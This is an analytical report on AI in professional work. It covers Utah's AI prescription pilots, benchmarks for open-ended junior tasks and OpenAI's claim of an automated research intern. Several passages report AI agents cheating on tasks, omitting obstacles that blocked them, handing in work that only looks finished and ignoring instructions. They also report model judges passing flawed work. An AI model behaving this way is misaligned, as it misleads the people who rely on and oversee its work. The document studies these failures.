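Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor. Patients keep all their usual rights to sue, and the companies must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or show that they can pay claims themselves. If one of Nolla's patients has a serious adverse event, the company must tell the regulators within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. Doctronic also agreed to cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from its pilot.

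The named doctor's position is less clear. The state tells the public in a list of questions and answers that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not enforce several rules, including some on unprofessional conduct, against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. By the third phase, the doctor named on most renewals will never have looked at the case. Such a doctor could still be sued, but has much less reason to fear losing their licence.

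Federal law still applies, because Utah can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should have reviewed it before launch, and whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to write the prescription. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The law firm Dinsmore notes in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* that the agency has deferred to states before. A company that relies on the FDA not intervening could lose its business if the agency changed its mind.

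### What stands between AI and the first visit

These obstacles can disappear at different times, and better models would remove only some of them, so predicting a single year when AI will be ready treats separate problems as one.

The model's ability is probably no longer the main obstacle in the narrow cases Utah chose. AMIE interviewed actors playing patients about as well as doctors did, and renewing a blood pressure prescription is much easier than that. It is still unclear whether a model can handle an unselected patient with an unknown problem, and especially whether it can recognise an emergency, which the trials have hardly tested.

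The need for physical examination is another limit. Doctronic avoids it by renewing existing treatment, and Nolla by choosing a disease that shows up in a photograph, but neither approach works for a lump in the abdomen or a crackle in the lungs. One solution is to have people do the hands-on work. In April 2025 the Chinese company Synyi AI and the Saudi hospital group Almoosa Health began a trial at a clinic in eastern Saudi Arabia. Patients described their symptoms to an AI on a tablet, and human assistants helped to collect images and measurements. The AI covered about 30 mostly respiratory illnesses and proposed treatments, which a human doctor had to approve. This arrangement can handle illnesses that Nolla's app can't, but it gives the AI less independence than Nolla's second stage would.

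Law and liability may take longest to change, since one state's permission covers one company and one list of drugs for 12 months at a time. Utah's office can end an agreement at any time for any reason. For a national forecast to come true, dozens of states, or Congress, would have to make the change permanent.

Payment gets less attention, but it ruined Babylon. At Utah's prices, the companies can hardly afford the supervision that the early stages require. If we assume a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, a two-minute check of a renewal costs $4, which is Doctronic's entire fee. Two checks cost $8, more than Nolla's cheapest plan brings in each month. The companies presumably accept losses now because they expect to need fewer doctors later. This gives them a strong incentive to move through the stages quickly, so the state has good reason to check their figures, as it says it does.

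Patients' trust is the hardest thing to judge from the pilots, because everyone in them chose to take part. Doctronic told Utah that it had handled more than 14 million chats, but accepting a prescription takes more trust than asking a free, anonymous question and being able to ignore the answer. Some institutions are already interested. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

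Investors are betting that the remaining obstacles will be overcome too. In November 2026 the smart-ring maker Oura announced plans to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that an executive from a wearables company spoke at an industry conference that month of the potential for "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". The comparison with cars is apt in one respect, since self-driving taxis also started in a few places, under permits that officials could withdraw. As a forecast, though, it is as vague as Altman's, because an app that treats acne without a doctor might already satisfy it, or it might require a machine that can take any patient who walks in.

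## How AI is tested on the open-ended work of junior professionals

In the Boston trial, doctors could compare AMIE's suggestions with a final diagnosis eight weeks later. Much of what junior lawyers, analysts and consultants write never has such an answer to be checked against. Writing a research memo is an open-ended task, meaning many different memos would be acceptable and someone has to judge how good each one is.

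Suppose a partner in a law firm emails a new associate, "Can you look into whether the client can get out of the warehouse lease?" The client rents three warehouses, so the associate has to find out which one the partner means. The lease is in one folder, and an amendment that changed the notice period is in an old email. A colleague remembers that the landlord once made a promise by phone. After reading the first draft of the associate's memo, the partner mentions that the client would rather stay and pay less rent, so the associate rewrites it. If the deadline for giving notice turns out to be Monday, the associate should call the partner at once instead of finishing the memo.

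The performance test in the bar exam is probably the closest a professional exam comes to this assignment, and it leaves most of it out:

| Part of the assignment | In the exam |
|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | The candidate receives exact instructions |
| Scattered files | One packet contains all the facts and law the candidate may use |
| Questions to colleagues | The candidate works alone |
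| Revision after comments | The candidate hands in one version |
| Knowing when to ask for help | There is nobody to ask |

Exam designers give every candidate the same task under the same conditions because they couldn't otherwise compare the results. People who test AI on office work usually do the same, for the same reason.

Producing documents is also only part of a professional's week. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who said core activities took up 47% of their time. They spent the rest on meetings, messages, administration and learning, or unproductively. The respondents had almost 11 years' experience on average, so juniors may divide their time differently.

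Researchers grade AI models' open-ended work in four main ways. They have experts compare it blind with a professional's work, ask whether a client would accept it, check it against a rubric, or have another AI model mark it. Three well-known benchmarks combine these methods differently, and their results give very different impressions of what AI can do.

### Blind comparison: GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a professional's finished work. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer from a price list. In another, a supervisor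 at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation received the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked them. When OpenAI published the benchmark in autumn 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by its competitor Anthropic. The experts rated its work as good as the professional's, or better, 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

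Blind comparison needs no list of correct answers, so it suits work that can be good in many ways. But it takes a lot of experts' time. OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each task, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so many verdicts depended on who was marking. They could sometimes guess which work came from AI, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

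Preferences also reflect both substance and appearance. GPT-5 followed instructions better than its competitors and lost mainly because of formatting. A prompt telling it to check its work thoroughly, mostly for layout problems, raised its win rate by five percentage points. The improvement matters because clients dislike unreadable slides, but it has little to do with whether a model understands insurance claims.

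Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They called about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of cases, they preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's.

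GDPval leaves out nearly everything that makes the warehouse assignment hard. Its requests contain all the necessary context, and the model can't ask questions or revise its work after comments. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. The shortened requests were still longer than a partner's one-line email, but GPT-5 did worse on them and had particular trouble working out the context.

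### Would a client accept it? The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). One project is to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds from photographs, and another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. The work is closer to a junior designer's or architect's than a junior lawyer's.

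Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but some work met every point and still fell short of professional standards.

At launch in October 2025, the best system, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many of the failures were obvious. Systems handed in corrupted files, drawings made of childish shapes, and in one case an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes.

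In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published new results, with Claude Fable 5 in first place at almost twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The current version of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a score of 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, the latest on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the best models can probably do better now.

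Asking about a client brings the grading close to the decision that matters in business, but the client is imaginary. The evaluators don't pay for the work or have to use it, and they spent an average of 11 minutes on each verdict. That is long enough to notice that a video stops after eight seconds, but some mistakes in a floor plan only appear when a builder tries to follow it. The method would suit legal work even less, since people hire lawyers partly because they can't judge legal advice themselves.

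Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also checked every piece of AI work that the evaluators had passed, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate.

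### Rubrics: APEX-Agents

The recruitment company Mercor built APEX-Agents to test AI on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Teams of experienced professionals took roles such as partner, associate and customer, and spent five to ten days on an invented project. They exchanged emails and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. The researchers saved this material as 33 "worlds" with an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks for models to complete using the files.

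In one of the legal tasks, the model must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The folders also contain files about another client and about privacy laws from outside Europe. APEX-Agents therefore includes scattered files like those in the warehouse assignment, but it doesn't include a vague request or colleagues. The model receives one clear instruction and can't ask anyone a question.

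Each task has a rubric of one to ten criteria, four on average, that an answer either meets or fails. The model passes a task only if its answer meets all of them. When the test launched in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 24.0%. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30%.

A rubric makes marking quicker and more consistent, but its writer has to foresee what a good answer might contain. In the warehouse case, a rubric might give marks for finding the right notice period and the amendment. An associate who suggested negotiating a lower rent would get no marks for it if the rubric's writer had not thought of that. Rubrics can also contain errors. When other professionals tried 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, the researchers found a minor problem in the instructions, rubric or description of about one task in ten, and then made corrections across the benchmark.

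Rubrics also tend to favour tasks with definite answers. In 422 of the 480 tasks the model only has to write a reply, and some replies are a single number, such as the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings. Reaching that number may take many steps, but it can be marked like an exam answer.

The rule that a model must meet every point greatly lowers the scores. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the points in an average task but passed only 24.0% of the tasks. The difference is even larger in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a newer benchmark of long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%, which is presumably higher because it gives partial credit. The strict rule makes sense for a figure that a bank is about to send to a client, but it is harsher than necessary for a junior's first draft, which a senior colleague expects to correct.

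### When a model does the marking

Vidgen and colleagues ran eight models on every task eight times, which required about 125,000 decisions about points in a rubric. They used another AI model's usual role as a grader, known as a model judge, to make these decisions. To test the judge, experts marked 747 of the same decisions without seeing its marks, and its marks matched theirs 98.5% of the time. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which also came first among the models tested, so it might have favored its own answers. In a small check, it graded them no more generously than those of other models.

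A Polish study found a model judge that was almost useless. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its members must pass an exam. Candidates are experienced lawyers, so this is not a junior's exam, but the written part resembles real legal work. They have two hours to read about a dispute and write a judgment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the 2025 exam under the same time limits, with access to a database of laws and past decisions. The official examiners marked the judgments. The researchers then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, along with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. Candidates need 50 points out of 100 to pass:

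| Model | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o comfortably passed all three models that the examiners had clearly failed. Its scores for the models also differed by only five points, while the examiners' scores differed by up to 29. They disagreed most about whether the models had chosen and applied the right laws, which was worth 30 points. The examiners gave all three models zero for this, and GPT-4o gave them all 28.

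The examiners admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first. GPT-4.1's was the most polished, but a closer reading showed that it had invented a legal problem and filled its reasoning with irrelevant decisions. GPT-4o seems to have graded the judgments on first impressions, but even that can't explain its marks for Bielik, whose judgment read like an outline and lacked parts that every judgment must have. The examiners gave Bielik one point out of 20 for structure, and GPT-4o gave it 15.

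The study covered only three judgments on one case and used a single AI judge that was already a year old. The examiners probably knew that they were marking AI work, which may have made them stricter, although they could point to specific errors, such as citations of articles of law that don't exist. A better AI judge with a more detailed rubric might come much closer to the examiners, as o1 did on the three human exams in the Brazilian bar study.

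Better judges have also failed on better work, however. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index that opens the files in the proper software and inspects them as a client would. The researchers adjusted it until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, as human evaluators had done. They then used it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
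| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help a company decide which of its models is better. But according to this judge, both of these models would have fulfilled a forecast that AI would complete 15% of these projects by July 2026, while neither would have according to the human evaluators.

The model judge for APEX-Agents worked so well because it only had to check short statements written by an expert, such as whether a reply contained a particular figure. GPT-4o also had a rubric, but its headings were as broad as "Factual Analysis", so it had to assess for itself whether the reasoning was sound. The judge for the Remote Labor Index had no list of points to check. Model judges therefore seem most reliable when an expert has already decided what to check, but a list of specific points is hardest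 to write for the most open-ended work.

### One model, three very different scores

GPT-5.2 took all three tests, though with different settings:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Work at least as good as a professional's | Every point in the rubric | Work a client would accept, at least as good as the freelancer's |
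| Who decides | Experts | A model judge | Trained evaluators |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 23% | 2.5% |

A reader might conclude from the first column alone that GPT-5.2 was ready to replace most office workers, or from the last column alone that it could do almost nothing they are paid for.

Task length explains only part of the difference, since GPT-5.2 did far better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, which has the shortest tasks. The type of work matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models are good at, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video and audio.

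The benchmarks also set different standards. GDPval compares the model's work with one professional's attempt, which may itself have faults, while in APEX-Agents a model fails a task if it misses a single point. The people who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could also try them on leading models and make them harder. The tasks weren't chosen to be typical, so a score of 24% on APEX-Agents doesn't mean that AI could do 24% of an analyst's assignments. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a newer model, treats GDPval as a test of the quality of a finished product and APEX-Agents as a complementary test of persistence through long work with many files.

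Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns against comparing its APEX-Agents results with those on the public leaderboard, where the models reason for as long as possible and use a newer version of the software. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour for each project. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, better software and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to run.

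These differences can decide whether a forecast comes true. Suppose that in early 2025 someone gave an 80% chance that AI would match professionals on most office tasks by February 2026. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.04 if GDPval settled the question and 0.64 if APEX-Agents did. A resolution criterion for open-ended work has to specify the tasks, the graders and the standard of success, and ideally how much time and money the model may use.

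### Thirty steps at 98%

Long assignments are difficult partly because small risks accumulate. Suppose the warehouse memo takes 30 steps, such as finding the lease, noticing the amendment and calculating the notice date, and an AI gets each step right 98% of the time. If any mistake ruins the memo, the chance of a good one is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. With 99% reliability per step it would be 74%, and with 99.8% it would be 94%. Reducing the error rate per step from 2% to 0.2% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it reduces the share of ruined memos from about 45% to 6%.

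This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. In real work, mistakes can often be corrected. An associate who misreads a date may notice the error when a later calculation gives an absurd result, and so may an AI that checks its work.

Gemini 3 Flash passed some APEX-Agents tasks reliably and failed most of the others on all eight attempts. It passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once and 13.4% every time. If it had had a 24% chance of passing each task on every attempt, it would have passed 89% at least once and almost none every time.

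An employer who can tell which tasks the AI always gets right can give it those. Running the AI again is unlikely to fix its failures on the others, and its average score is a poor guide to how it will do on any particular assignment.

### When one usable draft in eight is enough

An AI can save time long before it is reliable. Suppose a memo takes a person four hours and checking an AI's draft takes half an hour. If the draft is usable, the person is finished. If not, they write the memo themselves. When a proportion *w* of the drafts are usable, the average time in hours is:

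0.5 + 4(1 − *w*)

This average is less than four hours when *w* is greater than 0.5/4, or one in eight. At exactly one in eight, the time spent checking equals the time saved. If half of the drafts are usable, the average falls to two and a half hours.

A person is still needed to check every draft and, when only one draft in eight is usable, to write the other seven memos. Even if 95% of the drafts were usable, someone qualified would have to read them all to find the other 5%. The AI could replace that person only if it were so reliable that the employer could stop checking, or if its mistakes cost less than the checks. An employer might still hire fewer people before then. At 95%, a memo would take on average 42 minutes of a person's time instead of four hours, so a firm with a fixed number of memos to write would need less than a fifth of the working hours.

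Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula with times from GDPval and added the few minutes that the model takes. The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and checking the AI's work took 109. The break-even point is 109/404, or about 27%, more than twice as high as in the memo example, because checking takes a larger share of the time. GPT-4o produced good enough work 12.5% of the time, so by this calculation it would have slowed professionals down. GPT-5 did so 39% of the time and would have made them about 12% faster, although it finished the tasks 90 times as fast as they did.

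These are estimates, since nobody measured professionals working this way. The formula treats a rejected draft as worthless, although part of it may be useful. It also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft and leaves out the damage from a disastrous mistake that gets through.

### Work that only looks finished

Checking takes longer if the AI may have hidden a problem. One architecture project in the Remote Labor Index called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The evaluators could see this by opening the 3D model, but a client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

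Some AI agents cheat much more often than others. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two models with the same score on a benchmark could therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

An AI model that leaves out a problem can do as much harm as one that fakes a result. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduced the omissions.

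In the warehouse case, an associate who can't find the amendment should tell the partner. The memo will be incomplete, but the partner will know what to look for. A memo that doesn't mention the missing amendment looks better but is far more dangerous. Both memos fail under an all-or-nothing rubric, though a careless grader might pass the second. Unless the rubric gives credit for saying what is missing, a benchmark score can't show which kind of memo a model tends to write.

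Dishonest work also raises the break-even point. If the reviewer has to open every source and repeat the calculations, and checking the four-hour memo therefore takes an hour and a half, the AI saves time only when more than three in eight drafts are usable.

### Are open-ended tasks falling behind?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can check the result easily and conclusively, like a multiple-choice answer or a computer-checked proof. In September 2026, AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In July, the best published result on the Remote Labor Index still had AI failing more than four out of five projects.

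One likely cause is how developers train models. A program can check millions of attempts at a math problem and reward the correct ones. But an expert needs over an hour to compare two pieces of professional work, and a model judge may reward work that only looks good. If so, the difficulty of grading open-ended work makes forecasters' work harder and also slows the progress they are trying to predict.

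Scores on open-ended work have also risen quickly. The best score on GDPval went from 47.6% to 74% in less than five months, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine. Better software and larger budgets explain some of that rise, but probably not all of it, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same time limit and budget as each other and both beat every earlier model.

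It is harder to say how long the rise will continue. Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which assumes that longer tasks are harder. That was true of GDPval, where models did best on tasks of under two hours. But on the Remote Labor Index, models did at least as well on projects that had taken people longer. They can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

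The reply also applies only to what the benchmarks measure. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but they think that even near-perfect scores would not show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that their own benchmark leaves out projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team, both of which junior professionals do every day.

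A few researchers have begun to test AI on assignments from their own workplace. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that the staff of Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average on the rubrics. That February, one of Epoch's researchers had tried AI on his own tasks. It failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. The two tests used different tasks and standards, so they don't measure how much AI improved in those eight months.

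## Forecasts of an AI intern and of fewer entry-level jobs

OpenAI has also measured how much of its own staff's work AI can do, after first setting itself a deadline. In October 2025, Sam Altman forecast an "intern-level" assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* recounts. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Few forecasts about junior work name both a date and an employer, as this one did, but OpenAI was the employer, made the forecast and judged whether it had come true.

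### What OpenAI meant by an intern

OpenAI's description of the intern became more detailed as the deadline approached:

| Date | What the intern would do | How independently |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Intern-level" research assistance | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Tasks that would take a person a few days | Autonomously |
| April 2026 | Specific technical ideas | Alone, for less time than a full researcher |
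| September 2026 | Well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | "Under human direction" |

The March description comes from *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). It made the standard of "a few days" public six months before the announcement, so OpenAI did not invent that part to fit the result.

In an April interview, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, distinguished an AI intern from a full researcher by how long the system could work on its own and how specific its task had to be, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. An intern might test a particular idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation in a different way. He did not expect a system that year that could act on an instruction as broad as solving alignment, the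 problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

The final definition, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". "Direction" could mean that a supervisor sets a task on Monday and collects the result on Wednesday, or that the supervisor corrects the work every hour. Only the first fits the word "autonomous" in the March description, and it is much harder for an AI.

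None of the four descriptions includes a success rate. They also don't include human interns' results on the same tasks, so the claim can't show that AI has reached a task threshold.

### Three days of machine time for every human day

The announcement's most quoted figure is that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

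Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research "output" for each human day. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, more accurately calls it runtime. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for a day and keeps one of their answers, that adds four agent-workdays but fixes one bug. The number of agent-workdays would be the same if all four agents failed.

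OpenAI published an update on 18 November. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's customer prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Some of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models.

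These figures do show that researchers find the agents useful enough to keep running them. The September post also reports that OpenAI's researchers had begun to post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and that one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. These changes are better evidence of the agents' abilities than the number of hours they ran, because helping a colleague fix a broken experiment is a bounded task that a person used to do.

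### How often the agents succeeded

Success rates are closer to what the forecast was about. The November update gives the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in, grouped by how long OpenAI estimated each would take a person:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

At an OpenAI event on 29 September, Altman told developers, "We now have an AI research intern." Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that Tejal Patwardhan, who also led the work on GDPval, then said OpenAI's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help. This figure is consistent with the 35% in the table.

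Human help made a large difference. In the September post, OpenAI wrote that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention in the previous six months. An intervention is not a failure, since supervisors usually have to correct interns too.

The definition also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but these figures stop at eight hours, so there is the least evidence for the most demanding tasks. Success falls from 46% to 35% when the time a human would need doubles, and it would probably be lower still for a three-day task.

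### The AI that marked the work

OpenAI produced the September figures with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts tasks by whether they succeeded. The researchers took a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration*. They then counted only the tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine.

Suppose 40 of 100 tasks are judged to have succeeded and 40 to have failed, but the outcome of the other 20 is unclear. Leaving those 20 out gives a success rate of 50%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all 20 failed, to 60%, if all 20 succeeded.

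The unclear cases are probably not a random sample. It is harder to tell whether an analysis was good than whether a program ran, so the classifier probably drops more of the open-ended work, which AI tends to do worse. That would make the published rate too high. However, researchers who get what they need may close the session without saying so, and dropping those successes would lower the rate.

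The classifier can also make mistakes on the tasks it does count. If agents really completed 35% of them, and the classifier identified every success but also counted 15% of the failures as successes, the reported rate would be about 45%. A steady error would matter less for the trend, but newer models may fail in more convincing ways, and then part of the rise would come from misclassified failures rather than better research. In the Polish study, GPT-4o gave passing marks to three judgments that human examiners had clearly failed. OpenAI's classifier should do better, because it looked for an actual outcome instead of grading quality.

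Estimates of human time have a similar problem. If OpenAI overestimates how long a job would take a person, completing a two-hour task counts as a success in the four-to-eight-hour band. OpenAI's chart of monthly rates also leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so multi-day tasks, presumably the rarest, are the most likely to be missing.

The overall success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task and agents never improved, the overall rate would still rise from 36% to 52% if monitoring grew from a fifth of the work to half.

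Something like this may have happened, since monitoring was one of the categories in which agent use grew notably between January and August. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, and that its figures don't isolate changes in ability. Still, a change in the work given to agents would have to be very large to double the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks by itself, and the models OpenAI released over those months were also better by other measures.

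### Why agents did so little planning

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research that Epoch AI had defined, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more work in every phase, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

Because this measure counts tokens, planning would make up a small share even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI's other evidence suggests that agents didn't do all the planning. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and the researchers interviewed for the November update criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown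 AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Poor planning is weak evidence against the intern claim, because interns aren't expected to run a laboratory. It is stronger evidence against the 2028 forecast, but by November that evidence had begun to weaken. The interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

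### A company marking its own work

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result, and that nobody outside the company can check them. Most of this is true, though the phrase "a few days" had been public since March. But OpenAI never published a pass mark, and without one it is hard to see what result in September would have obliged the company to say it had missed the goal.

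OpenAI did publish a good deal that weakens its own case. It admits in the post that agents need significant human steering, that its measures of activity are hard to interpret, and that research as a whole will probably speed up less than those measures do. It reports a record number of experiments per researcher, but adds that it also had much more computing power. It counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A company that only wanted good publicity could have left all this out. The caveats make it more likely that OpenAI reported its numbers honestly, but they can't show that those numbers are enough to establish that it has an AI intern.

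Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, a comparison that the definition does not make. The reporter added that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce.

Brown supervises this kind of work and knows what good interns can do, so his opinion is worth more than most. OpenAI's interns are also a high standard for comparison, since the people queuing at its stand were doctoral students in AI. But he works for the company that sells the model, and he stated a preference rather than reporting a measurement. He may have been thinking of speed and convenience as much as quality. An agent that takes ten minutes and fails at half of its tasks can be more useful than a student who takes a week and succeeds at most of them.

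The phrase "most tasks" also leaves out much of the reason for internships, which companies use partly to decide whom to hire later and students use to learn. If OpenAI ended its internships because agents did the work, AI would have crossed a role threshold there. A shortage of internships isn't enough to show this, because a company can also cut them to save its researchers' time or to hire more experienced people.

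In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff for the November update, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the answers may overstate what staff would really give up. The result also doesn't mean that agents could do the jobs of that 40%, since the people who remained would be directing them.

### What an outside test would need

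An outside test could follow the one in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave those questions to AI agents, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend on computing and AI models. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

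The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. When weaknesses came up in their own automated reviews, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

The agents were given open-ended questions and no guidance, so the test was closer to a researcher's work than an intern's and doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about well-defined tasks. However, the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, a failure that would worry an intern's supervisor. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that reviewers who know a paper is AI-generated may prefer their own approach, and that some of the team are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate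 itself.

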